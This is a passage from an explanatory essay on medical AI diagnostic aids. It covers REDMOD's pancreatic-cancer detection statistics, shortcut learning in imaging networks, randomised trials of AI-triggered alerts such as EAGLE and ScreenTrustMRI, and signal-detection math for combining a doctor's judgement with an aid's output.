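The radiologists found fewer cancers than REDMOD partly because they were more reluctant to raise an alarm. REDMOD's hit rate was almost twice their 38.9%, but it also raised more false alarms. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* reports that the radiologists correctly cleared 92.2% of the healthy patients, a false-alarm rate of about 8%, compared with 19% for REDMOD.

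The formula for d′ separates this reluctance from skill. The radiologists' d′ is z(0.389) − z(0.078), or about 1.1, and REDMOD's is about 1.5. By this formula, if the radiologists had lowered their threshold until they also raised false alarms for 19% of healthy patients, they would have found about 60% of the cancers. On this estimate, the difference in threshold accounts for about 21 of the 34 percentage points between the two hit rates, and the program's greater skill for about 13.

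This estimate assumes bell curves of equal width and combines the results of only two readers. Hall (2026), in *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection*, reports that these readers had three years of experience after residency, so more experienced specialists might have done better. Still, a d′ of 1.1 is well above chance, which suggests that many of these cancers were probably at least partly visible.

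The gap was wider for scans taken more than two years before diagnosis. BMJ Group reports hit rates of 68% for the program and 23% for the radiologists. This is consistent with the visible signs appearing later than the texture changes, but the researchers cautioned that these comparisons included few patients.

REDMOD's AUC of 0.82 was also lower than that of an earlier model by some of the same researchers. *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection* reports that the earlier model had an AUC of 0.98 on the same kind of scan, while the radiologists who read the scans scored 0.66. The two studies used different test sets, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the drop is a reason to treat very high early results with caution.

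### What a REDMOD alert means

The share of REDMOD's alerts that are right depends on how common the disease is among the people scanned. Bayes' rule gives the answer for any group:

odds of cancer after an alert = odds before the alert × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

For REDMOD, the ratio in brackets is 0.73 ÷ 0.189, or about 3.9. If 1% of the people scanned will develop the cancer, an alert turns odds of 1 to 99 into about 3.9 to 99, a probability of just under 4%. The table gives the results for other groups, assuming the program's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same.

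| Share who will develop the cancer | Share of alerts that are right | False alerts for each right one | Risk when there is no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 259 | 0.03% |
| 1% | 4% | 26 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 17% | 5 | 1.7% |
| 13% (the test set) | 36% | 2 | 5% |

An alert roughly quadruples a patient's estimated risk of future cancer, and the absence of an alert reduces it to about a third of its starting value. When the starting risk is 1%, an alert is not enough to justify treating the patient as though they had cancer. It could justify a further test, if that test is safe and accurate enough to use on 27 people to find one future cancer.

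A stricter threshold would help only a little. Under the bell-curve model, REDMOD's hit rate would have to fall to about 37% for one alert in ten to be right at a prevalence of 1%. The number of false alerts is also why screening programmes usually avoid rare diseases. *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer* notes that the US Preventive Services Task Force advises against screening people for pancreatic cancer unless they are known to be at high risk.

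Goenka, the study's senior author, told GI & Hepatology News that the program would most likely be used first among patients with newly diagnosed diabetes and other signs of risk. Cancer is more common in such a group, so a larger share of alerts would be correct, as in the lower rows of the table. But the false-alarm rate might also change, because diabetes or its causes could alter the texture of a pancreas that has no cancer. Mayo Clinic is testing the program on patients at higher risk in a prospective study called AI-PACED, which also records false alarms.

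### When the signal is a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in researchers' data but is not tied to the condition itself. For example, *SHORTKIT-ML* cites networks that used chest drains to identify a collapsed lung. Doctors use drains to treat a collapsed lung, so these networks would do well on patients already diagnosed and poorly on those who most needed a diagnosis.

In 2020, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system with the same kind of data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The 408 X-rays from COVID-19 patients came from scientific articles and websites, while more than 112,000 X-rays from other patients came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as how technicians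 positioned patients, therefore predicted the disease.

The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. The researchers suspected that the networks were relying on the small letters technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, because the style of the letters differed between sources. They swapped the letters between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and one of another patient, which multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the second patient by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

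A doctor can see the letters and the shoulders. But if the network gives only a score, the doctor has no reason to think either affected it, and will probably assume the score reflects something in the lungs. When the shortcut is imperceptible, the doctor would not find the mistake even by looking carefully at the right part of the image.

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily networks can find shortcuts by training them to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate, although nobody believes that eating beans leaves a mark on the knee. InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the networks relied on differences such as which X-ray equipment and clinic were used. People who attend different clinics may eat differently,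 so a network that can recognise the clinic can guess their diet better than chance.

The researchers tried to remove these clues but had little success, because the networks found others. Healthcare in Europe reports that a network could even learn to predict the year a clinic took an X-ray. The networks predicted diet better than chance, so a track record from these clinics would have made the prediction look genuine. Its absurdity showed that it was not. Predicting cancer from the texture of a pancreas is plausible, so researchers need other ways to find out what that prediction is based on.

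### Testing for shortcuts

Researchers most often test a network on data from other hospitals. A shortcut that exists at only one hospital, such as a particular style of lettering, won't work on that data, so the network's accuracy will fall. Accuracy can also fall for other reasons, such as milder disease among the second hospital's patients. DeGrave and colleagues checked for this by counting a patient as a COVID-19 case only when a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in the X-ray, and accuracy still fell.

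But some shortcuts work at every hospital. If men catch a disease more often than women, a network that recognises men will predict the disease to some extent at any hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, and whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the front or the back. Hospitals may choose the beam's direction according to how ill the patient is. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that good results on outside data cannot rule out shortcuts.

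REDMOD has passed part of this test. BMJ Group reports that it correctly cleared about 81% of 539 patients from several hospitals and 87.5% of 80 patients in a public collection, so its false-alarm rate did not rise at other hospitals. These figures do not measure how many cancers it would find there.

Masking part of an image tests whether a network needs that part. If a network can still detect pneumonia after researchers cover the lungs, it must be using something else. When Gichoya and colleagues removed any one square of an X-ray, the networks could still predict race because the remaining squares carried the same information. Likewise, a network might use the hospital's lettering when it is there, even if it doesn't need it. Swapping the letters, as DeGrave and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the network uses them.

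REDMOD measures only the pancreas, which is a form of masking, so letters at the edge of the image cannot affect its score. But a scanner's settings affect the texture of the whole scan, including the pancreas, and masking cannot remove that effect.

Filtering shows how fine the useful detail is. Hall reports that REDMOD's filtered features, which make up 90% of the total, gave an 8% higher AUC than unfiltered ones. This supports the claim that the program relies on subtle texture, but it does not show whether the texture comes from the disease, because scanners and image-processing software also leave fine patterns. According to the mammogram study, a network may fail on filtered images merely because they are unfamiliar, so researchers need to retrain it on filtered images before concluding that the filter removed essential information.

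Researchers can control for the scanner more directly by matching patients with healthy people who were scanned on the same machine at the same hospital, so that neither the machine nor the hospital predicts the disease. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, and these networks could still predict race, so differences between hospitals cannot be the whole explanation. Matching cannot rule out differences that researchers did not think of or record, such as a technician positioning sicker patients differently.

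Matching can also be imperfect. REDMOD's developers matched patients by age, sex and scan date, according to BMJ Group, but the future cancer patients were 69 on average and the comparison group 64. The retinal studies show that networks can estimate age from medical images, and they might also be able to estimate it from the texture of a pancreas. If ages in both groups had a standard deviation of about ten years, age alone would give a d′ of about 0.5, much less than REDMOD's 1.5. Age is therefore unlikely to explain most of REDMOD's success, but it might explain some.

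BMJ Group also calls the program's signal reliable because, for 90–92% of scans, the program gave the same answer on a scan of the same patient taken some months earlier. This means the score is not mostly random noise. But a patient's age and build change little in a few months, so a program that relied on them would be just as consistent.

Researchers can also search a dataset for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one suspected shortcut, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. The networks detected both in a popular collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Each network can detect only the kind of shortcut it was designed to find.

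The knee study suggests a way to check for shortcuts without guessing them in advance. Researchers could train a network on the same scans to predict something the organ cannot plausibly reveal, such as the patient's taste in food. If the network succeeds, the scans contain clues about where or when they were taken, or about who the patients are. The diagnostic network might not be using those clues, but its developers would then have to show that it isn't.

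## Have patients benefited from advice based on such signals?

A network that detects disease in stored scans may still not help patients. Doctors may ignore its alerts or have been about to make the same diagnosis anyway, or the treatment may not work. To find out whether the network helps, researchers need randomised trials, in which chance decides whose care includes it. The two groups should then be alike in other respects, so a large difference in their outcomes probably comes from the network.

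A trial may show that doctors made more diagnoses without showing that patients received better treatment or lived longer. In *When Medical AI Is Lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol reviewed 88 randomised trials of medical AI. Most measured an intermediate result, such as whether doctors detected a growth in the bowel, and none had death as its main outcome.

### An alert that prompts an ultrasound

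The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A low value means the heart pumps weakly. Drugs can delay heart failure in people with this condition, but many have no symptoms and so go undiagnosed. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, measures the ejection fraction directly, while a network like the one Attia and colleagues trained predicts from an electrocardiogram whether it is low.

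The EAGLE trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), tested whether such a network was useful in ordinary practice. Researchers randomised 120 primary-care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals. The network analysed routine electrocardiograms from 22,641 adults without known heart failure, but only the teams in the intervention group received its results.

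*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that, after a positive result, these clinicians received an email suggesting that they consider an echocardiogram and reminding them of a report in the patient's record. The report briefly described the algorithm and gave a phone number for questions. Clinicians received further emails if they neither ordered the scan nor explained why they hadn't.

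The network flagged about 6% of patients. Clinicians in the intervention group, who received the alerts, ordered an echocardiogram for 49.6% of their flagged patients, compared with 38.1% in the control group, where clinicians did not know whom the network had flagged. Within 90 days, 19.5% of flagged patients in the intervention group had a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction (50% or less), compared with 14.5% in the control group. The odds ratio was 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 1.08 to 1.91. Among all patients, 2.1% in the intervention group and 1.6% in the control group had a new diagnosis, an odds ratio of 1.32 (1.01 to 1.61).

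Every 100 alerts led to about 11 or 12 extra scans and five extra diagnoses. If every diagnosis came from a scan, about 43% of the extra scans found a low ejection fraction, compared with 38% of the scans that clinicians in the control group ordered for flagged patients. So the patients whom clinicians tested only because of the alerts were about as likely to have the condition as those they would have tested anyway.

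The alerts may not explain the whole difference of 0.5 percentage points between the groups. Flagged patients account for only about 0.3 points of it. The rest came from patients clinicians received no email about, so some of it may be due to chance.

### A similar alert for hospital patients

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a similar alert at an academic hospital in Taiwan. They randomised 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not heart specialists. When the network flagged a patient in the intervention group, an alert appeared on the doctor's screen, and the doctor decided whether to investigate.

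Within 30 days, 13.0% of flagged patients in the alert group had a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction, compared with 8.9% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in two groups, was 1.55 (1.08 to 2.21). Among all patients, the figures were 1.5% and 1.1%, with a hazard ratio of 1.50 (1.11 to 2.03).

Unlike the clinicians in EAGLE, these doctors did not order more scans. In the alert group, 231 of the 629 flagged patients (37%) had an echocardiogram, compared with 248 of 583 (43%) in the control group. But among the patients scanned, 34.2% of the alert group had a low ejection fraction, compared with 20.2% of the control group. In an unplanned analysis, Tsai and colleagues found that 29.3% of flagged patients in the alert group saw a cardiologist, compared with 23.5% in the control group. Perhaps the alert worked by giving doctors a reason to ask specialists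 who were better at choosing whom to scan.

### What the confirmatory test contributes

In both trials, the alert helped doctors decide whom to examine with a confirmatory test that people can read. Because the alert did not determine anyone's treatment, the imperceptible feature only has to be good enough to choose whom to test, which is much easier than diagnosing.

In earlier testing, the network in the Taiwanese trial flagged 72.4% of patients with a low ejection fraction and 10.9% of those without one. If 300 of 10,000 patients had a low ejection fraction, the network would flag 217 of them, along with about 1,057 people whose hearts pump normally, so only 17% of its alerts would be right. If doctors treated everyone it flagged, they would treat about five people unnecessarily for each one who needed it. If they instead gave everyone it flagged an accurate scan, they would find the same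 217 patients and treat nobody by mistake. This would take 1,274 scans, compared with 10,000 for scanning every patient.

The scan corrects the network's false alarms but not its misses. The other 83 patients would be diagnosed only if a doctor had another reason to test them. A patient without an alert could even be worse off if the doctor took that to mean no scan was needed.

Doctors can also use a readable test to check whether the alerts are informative. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports more detailed results from EAGLE, using a stricter ejection fraction cutoff of 40%. Among patients who had a scan, about 22% of those the network had flagged were at or below this cutoff, compared with about 1% of those it had not flagged. Clinicians chose whom to scan, so these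 groups are not random samples, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

### Choosing women for an MRI

In EAGLE, clinicians could disregard the alert. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial in which a program chose which women to invite for an MRI. Women were eligible if radiologists had judged their mammogram normal but the program gave it a score in roughly the top 7%.

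The score combines three kinds of prediction: the woman's risk of developing breast cancer within five years, how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and whether the image contains signs of cancer now. Of the 3,821 women invited, 1,315 (34%) agreed to take part. The researchers randomised 663 of them to have an MRI scan, and 559 had one.

The scans led to breast cancer diagnoses in 36 women, or 64 per 1,000 scans (47 to 88). The rate was 16.5 per 1,000 in DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial that selected women for MRI because they had extremely dense breast tissue. The score may be a better basis than density for choosing whom to scan, but the trials took place in different countries with different volunteers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

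Salim and colleagues acknowledge that the mammograms for some of these cancers show subtle suspicious findings in hindsight, and they plan to ask radiologists to read the images again. For 16 of the 36 cancers, the score for general risk or for hidden tumours was higher than the score for signs of cancer. The program may therefore have selected some women without detecting a tumour, because a mammogram was likely to miss one in their breasts.

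It is also too early to say that the women benefited. The 2024 report covers only those who had an MRI, so it has no comparison group. Some of the 36 cancers might have grown too slowly to cause harm, and the next mammogram might have caught others in time. The trial's main outcome is the number of advanced cancers in each group within 27 months, and follow-up was due to end in August 2025.

The Dutch DENSE trial gives some reason for optimism about MRI itself. Salim and colleagues report that cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were 50% less common among women invited to have an MRI than among women who were not invited. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* gives a reduction of more than 80% for women who had the scan. The 50% figure is the fairer estimate, because women who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline.

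### When no test can settle the alert

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an alert based on a prediction that a patient would die within 90 days. No test can confirm this in advance, whereas an ultrasound can confirm that a heart pumps weakly. The trial included 15,965 patients in the care of 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the researchers randomised individual patients, so a physician could receive alerts about some patients and not others.

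The network sent an alert when a patient's risk score was higher than 95% of the scores in an earlier, broader population. About one in ten of the hospital patients passed this threshold. *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events* (Iapoce, 2024) reports that the physician received a smartphone message that warned of a high risk of death and ended, "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions." It linked to the electrocardiogram and the network's prediction. The message recommended no particular test or treatment, so it would be hard to say how often physicians followed it.

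Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, a hazard ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99). Almost all of the difference was among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, for whom the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). According to Topol, this amounts to seven fewer deaths per 100 of these patients, a benefit he compares to that of the most effective medical treatments. However, the confidence interval for this group is wide, ranging from a 10% to a 47% reduction in the hazard of death.

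Lin and colleagues could not fully explain how the alerts prevented deaths. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died from heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group. That difference accounts for only about two of the seven deaths prevented per 100 high-risk patients. The physicians may have examined these patients more closely and found other problems in time to treat them.

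It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from features that the physicians could not perceive. The network's risk score rose with the patient's age, heart rate and score on a standard early-warning scale, all of which a physician can check. The alert may have worked partly by reminding physicians to pay attention to visibly ill patients. Researchers could test this by sending the same alert about patients chosen by the early-warning scale alone and comparing the results.

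The trial's design may have exaggerated the number of lives saved, because the same physicians treated both groups and knew which patients had an alert. If intensive-care beds were scarce, giving one to a flagged patient in the alert group might have kept an equally ill patient in the control group from getting one. Many of the researchers could also profit from sales of the system. The result is important enough that an independent team should repeat the trial, perhaps randomising whole hospitals.

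Without a confirmatory test, physicians cannot learn much from their own cases. If a flagged patient survives, the physician cannot tell whether the alert was false or the extra care worked. Only a comparison with similar patients whose physicians received no alert can distinguish these possibilities. Until such a comparison has been made, physicians should respond to an alert only in ways that would be acceptable even if it were false, which usually allows closer attention but rules out removing the pancreas.

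### Long-range scores and the AI-PACED study

Long-range scores are harder to check with a follow-up test, which can find a tumour only once it is large enough to see. REDMOD's alerts typically came more than a year before diagnosis. If a doctor orders another scan and it looks normal, the alert may have been false, or the tumour may still be too small. The normal result could reassure a patient who will later develop cancer.

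Mayo Clinic's *AI-Augmented Imaging For Early Detection Of Pancreatic Cancer* describes AI-PACED, a study of whether repeated CT scans, analysed with AI, and stored blood samples can find pancreatic cancer earlier than waiting for symptoms would. Participants must have newly developed diabetes and a high score on ENDPAC, a scale of pancreatic-cancer risk. Mayo Clinic says the study will record clinical outcomes as well as the accuracy of REDMOD, the AI model.

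The study is small and at an early stage. FindATrial's *Screening to improve early detection of pancreatic cancer in high-risk adults* gives a planned enrolment of 100 people aged 50 to 85 at one site in Minnesota. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's undated entry, *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer*, lists enrolment as due to begin in one month. If five of the 100 participants had an early cancer and REDMOD performed as it did before, it would flag about four of them and 18 people without cancer. A study of this size could show whether such a programme is practical and how doctors deal with false alarms, but it is far too small to show whether the programme saves lives.

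### More diagnoses, better treatment and longer life

The four trials provide very different amounts of evidence on the three outcomes.

| Trial | More diagnoses | Better treatment | Longer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | Yes | Most diagnosed patients received drugs, but this is not a comparison between groups | A projection only |
| Tsai and colleagues | Yes | More visits to a cardiologist | No difference at 30 days |
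| ScreenTrustMRI | 36 cancers found, without a comparison group | Not part of the 2024 report | Not part of the 2024 report |
| Lin and colleagues | Not the aim | More intensive care | Fewer deaths at 90 days |

The strongest evidence is that such advice leads to more diagnoses, and this evidence extends to other kinds of recording. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a 1,232-patient trial of an aid that analyses heart sounds and electrocardiograms from a digital stethoscope. Doctors found weak pumping of the heart in 4.1% of patients screened with the aid and 2.0% of those who received standard care. The trial took place in Nigeria and concerned heart disease related to pregnancy, according to *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*.

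There is less evidence of better treatment. Thao and colleagues report that 95.3% of patients diagnosed in EAGLE received at least one prescription, and 91.3% received beta-blockers, which reduce the strain on the heart. But doctors also prescribe these drugs for high blood pressure, so some patients may already have been taking them. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* describes a British trial with a more informative measure. The trial compares how many patients are diagnosed with heart failure through a hospital admission with how many are diagnosed in the community. If the stethoscope helps doctors act earlier, fewer patients should be diagnosed in an emergency.

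EAGLE's only evidence on longer life is a projection. Thao and colleagues used a model to estimate that the alerts would add an average of 0.014 years of healthy life per patient, or about five days, at an extra cost of $386. The model assumes that everyone diagnosed receives treatment and benefits from it as patients did in earlier drug trials, so the estimate is not evidence that they benefited.

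The estimate also seems too high. In the same model, patients who actually have a low ejection fraction gain only about 0.05 years. These patients make up about 3% of the total, based on the accuracy figures that Thao and colleagues use, and the others cannot benefit from the diagnosis. The average gain should therefore be about 0.0015 years, or half a day.

*Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of such systems for detecting structural heart disease, concludes that trials have shown earlier detection but no reduction in deaths or hospital stays for heart failure, and no improvement in the use of recommended drugs. It advises against widespread use until larger, longer trials have reported. However, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither EAGLE nor the trial by Tsai and colleagues was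 designed to detect such benefits.

In the Taiwanese inpatient trial, 4.3% of patients in the alert group and 4.5% in the control group died within 30 days, a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). The alerts led to only about four extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients, so even if treatment had saved one in ten of those people within a month, the death rate would have fallen by 0.04 percentage points. The trial could not have detected such a small change, so its result is weak evidence about whether an earlier diagnosis helps the person who receives it.

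A much larger trial, with 142,250 people in England, studied Galleri, a blood test for many cancers that looks for chemical signs no doctor can see. CLP's *Galleri Multi-Cancer Blood Test Reduces Stage IV Diagnoses* reports results that the test's maker, GRAIL, announced in 2026. The trial missed its main goal, a reduction in the combined number of stage III and stage IV cancers. Stage IV diagnoses for 12 chosen cancers did fall, by 22% in the second year of screening and 26% in the third. This is encouraging, but it was a secondary outcome and does not yet show that the test helps people live longer.

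### The costs of false alarms and ignored alerts

A false alarm that leads only to an ultrasound does little physical harm, but it costs money. Thao and colleagues put the price of an echocardiogram at $1,801 and assume that the network's analysis adds $50 to each electrocardiogram. On these figures, each extra diagnosis among EAGLE's flagged patients cost about $4,000 in additional echocardiograms and $17,000 in analysis. The analysis costs more because clinics must pay to analyze every electrocardiogram, and the network flags only 6% of them.

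In ScreenTrustMRI, radiologists could read the confirmatory MRI themselves, but it also produced false alarms and left some cases unresolved. Radiologists saw something that needed further examination in 95 of the 559 women. Doctors biopsied 71 of them, and 35 of those did not have cancer. For the other 24, doctors could not locate or sample the suspicious area and planned to repeat the MRI over the next two years.

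Most of the mortality alerts also concerned patients who would have survived at least 90 days without one. Topol's figures imply that about 23% of high-risk patients in the control group, where no alerts were given, died within that period. Extra intensive care for patients who would survive without it is expensive and can expose them to infections and unnecessary invasive procedures.

Ignoring alerts can also harm patients. Despite the reminders, clinicians in EAGLE did not scan 349 of the 692 patients whom the network flagged in the intervention group. Some clinicians may have had good reasons, such as a patient being too frail to benefit from treatment. But if the unscanned patients were even half as likely as the scanned ones to have an ejection fraction of 40% or less, about 40 of them had it, in addition to the 78 found by scans.

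The share of flagged patients who had a scan also overstates how much clinicians relied on the network. Clinicians in the control group scanned 38% of flagged patients without knowing about the alerts, so the alerts changed the decision for only about one in nine flagged patients.

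## How should advice and judgement be combined in theory?

Clinicians in the EAGLE trial scanned half of the patients the network flagged. Whether that was too few depends on how far an alert should change a doctor's mind. Probability theory gives an exact answer if the doctor knows how often the aid errs and how its errors relate to the doctor's own.

### Bayes' rule with two sources of evidence

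A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a diagnosis. It is the probability of that evidence in a true case, divided by its probability in a non-case. For an alert from REDMOD, the pancreatic-cancer program, it is about 3.9. The doctor's own impression of a scan also has a likelihood ratio, and under conditional independence the two multiply, as independent probabilities do:

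odds after both = odds before × likelihood ratio of the user's evidence × likelihood ratio of the aid's output

The table applies this rule to a patient with a 1% starting risk, using the hit and false-alarm rates of REDMOD and of the radiologists in its comparison study.

| Radiologist | REDMOD | Combined likelihood ratio | Risk of future cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Alert | 19 | 16% |
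| Suspicious | No alert | 1.7 | 1.6% |
| Normal | Alert | 2.6 | 2.5% |
| Normal | No alert | 0.2 | 0.2% |

A doctor who sees a normal pancreas but receives an alert should therefore put the risk at about 2.5%. The alert alone would raise the risk to almost 4%, and the normal appearance lowers it only a little, because most of these cancers looked normal to the radiologists. All four figures assume that the radiologists' errors were conditionally independent of the program's, which may be false.

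Whether the doctor should order a follow-up at a 2.5% risk depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to order an unnecessary follow-up. If a missed cancer is 30 times as bad, a follow-up is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 1 in 31, or about 3.2%. The alert alone would justify a follow-up, but the alert together with a normal reading would not.

The calculation uses the aid's error rates but no information about how the aid reached its result, so a doctor who cannot see the texture pattern can do the same arithmetic as one who can. An explanation of the pattern could still help the doctor judge whether the error rates apply to a particular patient.

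Many aids report a probability, which already includes the base rate, so a user who combines it with their own must avoid counting the base rate twice. For example, suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the doctor and the aid each estimate one patient's risk at 30%. Each has raised the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. If their evidence is conditionally independent, the combined odds are 1/9 × 3.9 × 3.9, or about 1.65, a probability of 62%. Averaging the two probabilities would leave the estimate at 30%, ignoring that each source adds separate evidence of disease.

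### Graded advice

In *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, Sorkin and Dai (1994) worked out how best to combine opinions that vary in strength, and the highest detection performance that a group of observers can achieve. The same mathematics applies when the group is a person and a machine.

Suppose a user has a d′ of 2 and an aid has a d′ of 3, close to the values in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments. Half of the cases are true, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. If each works alone with a threshold in the middle, the user is right 84% of the time and the aid 93%.

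Each party's evidence about a case can be expressed as a number of standard deviations above or below that middle point. The user's evidence averages +1 for true cases and −1 for non-cases, and the aid's averages +1.5 and −1.5. With bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is simply d′ times the evidence. Multiplying likelihood ratios means adding their logarithms, so the best combined score is

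2 × user's evidence + 3 × aid's evidence

and the answer is yes if the score is above zero. Each opinion receives a weight equal to its d′. If a case looks slightly negative to the user, at −0.5, and positive to the aid, at +1, the score is −1 + 3 = 2. The odds are then e², or about 7.4 to 1, that the case is true.

The score averages 2 × 1 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5 for true cases and −6.5 for non-cases, a gap of 13. Its standard deviation is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6, because independent variation adds in squares. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the d′ of the pair, and the general formula is

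team d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

In this example the result is √13, or 3.61, and the pair is right 96.4% of the time. The pair makes 36 errors in 1,000 cases, while the aid alone would make 67. Psychologists call it complementarity when a human and an aid do better together than either does alone.

Slightly wrong weights do little harm when the user and the aid have similar skill. If the user gave both opinions equal weight, the team's d′ would be (2 + 3)/√2, or 3.54. But if the user's own d′ were only 0.5, equal weights would give the team a d′ of 2.5, well below the aid's 3, while the correct weights would give 3.04. Users therefore need to know how good they are, as well as how good the aid is.

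### Yes-or-no advice

Many aids give only an alert or no alert, which discards the difference between a strong signal and one that barely crossed the threshold. If the user in the example also reduced their judgement to yes or no, combining the two judgements would be no better than using the aid alone. When the two disagree, the aid is right 72% of the time, so the best policy would be to follow it every time.

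The user can contribute by keeping track of how strong their own evidence is. In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin proposed that a user should respond to an alert by changing the threshold for saying yes. After an alert, weak evidence is enough for a yes. Without one, the user should demand strong evidence. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the best position for the threshold, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally costly:

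c = log( (1 − p) / p ) / d′

Here c is the threshold's distance from the middle point, d′ is the user's own sensitivity, and p is the probability of a true case given the aid's output. In the example, p is 0.933 after an alert, so (1 − p)/p is 0.072. Its natural logarithm is −2.64, and dividing by 2 gives a threshold of −1.32. Without an alert, the threshold is +1.32.

The average non-case looks like −1 to this user, so a threshold of −1.32 means that the user should overrule an alert only when the case looks more clearly negative than the average non-case.

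The team's hit rate combines the true cases that the aid flagged with those that it missed:

team hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c₊) × H + Φ(d′/2 − c₋) × (1 − H)

H is the aid's hit rate, c₊ and c₋ are the user's thresholds with and without an alert, and Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a value. The user says yes to Φ(1 + 1.32), or 99%, of true cases after an alert and to Φ(1 − 1.32), or 37.5%, without one. The team's hit rate is therefore 0.99 × 0.933 + 0.375 × 0.067, or about 0.949. The same formula gives a false-alarm rate of 0.051 when −d′/2 replaces d′/2 and the aid's false-alarm rate replaces H. Together, these rates give the team a d′ of 3.27.

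In 1,000 cases, the aid makes 67 errors. The user corrects 25 of them but wrongly overrules the aid about 9 times, leaving 51 errors. An ideal user of this aid would overrule it in only about 35 of the 1,000 cases.

Meyer and Kuchar (2021), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, offer a shortcut for the same calculation:

team d′ ≈ √(d₁² + d₂² − 0.3 d₁d₂)

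This gives 3.35 in the example, or 95.3% correct, slightly more than the exact 94.9%. The last term is roughly the loss from reducing the aid's evidence to one of two answers. The approximation assumes that the aid's threshold is set at the best place for the pair.

Meyer and Kuchar conclude that combining a user with an aid often improves little on the better of the two alone, and that wrong weights can sharply reduce performance. Both problems appear in the example. Suppose the user moves the threshold in the right direction after each output, but only half as far as they should. The pair is then right 93.0% of the time, slightly less often than the aid alone. Bartlett and McCarley also describe a cruder policy, in which the user settles every disagreement by tossing a coin and the pair's accuracy falls to 89%.

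| How the decision is made | d′ | Correct | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 2.00 | 84.1% | 159 |
| Coin toss when they disagree | 2.42 | 88.7% | 113 |
| Threshold moved half as far as it should be | 2.95 | 93.0% | 70 |
| Aid alone | 3.00 | 93.3% | 67 |
| Yes-or-no advice, best thresholds | 3.27 | 94.9% | 51 |
| Graded advice, equal weights | 3.54 | 96.1% | 39 |
| Graded advice, best weights | 3.61 | 96.4% | 36 |

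The last three rows show what a perfect user could achieve. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) notes that real users typically fall short of the best possible performance.

### When both make the same mistakes

All these figures assume conditional independence. If the user and the aid tend to err on the same cases, the second opinion partly repeats the first. Sorkin and Dai noted in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection* (1993) that the ideal group's performance depends on this overlap as well as on its members' skill.

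The correlation r measures the overlap. It runs from −1 to 1 and describes how far the random variation in the two parties' evidence moves together among true cases, and likewise among non-cases. If half the variance in each party's evidence comes from something that affects both equally, such as blur from the patient's breathing, r is 0.5. With the best weights for graded advice, the formula for the team becomes

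team d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r d₁d₂) / (1 − r²)

For the user with a d′ of 2 and the aid with a d′ of 3, it gives these results:

| Correlation r | Team d′ | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 4.27 | 98.4% |
| 0 | 3.61 | 96.4% |
| 0.3 | 3.21 | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 93.7% |
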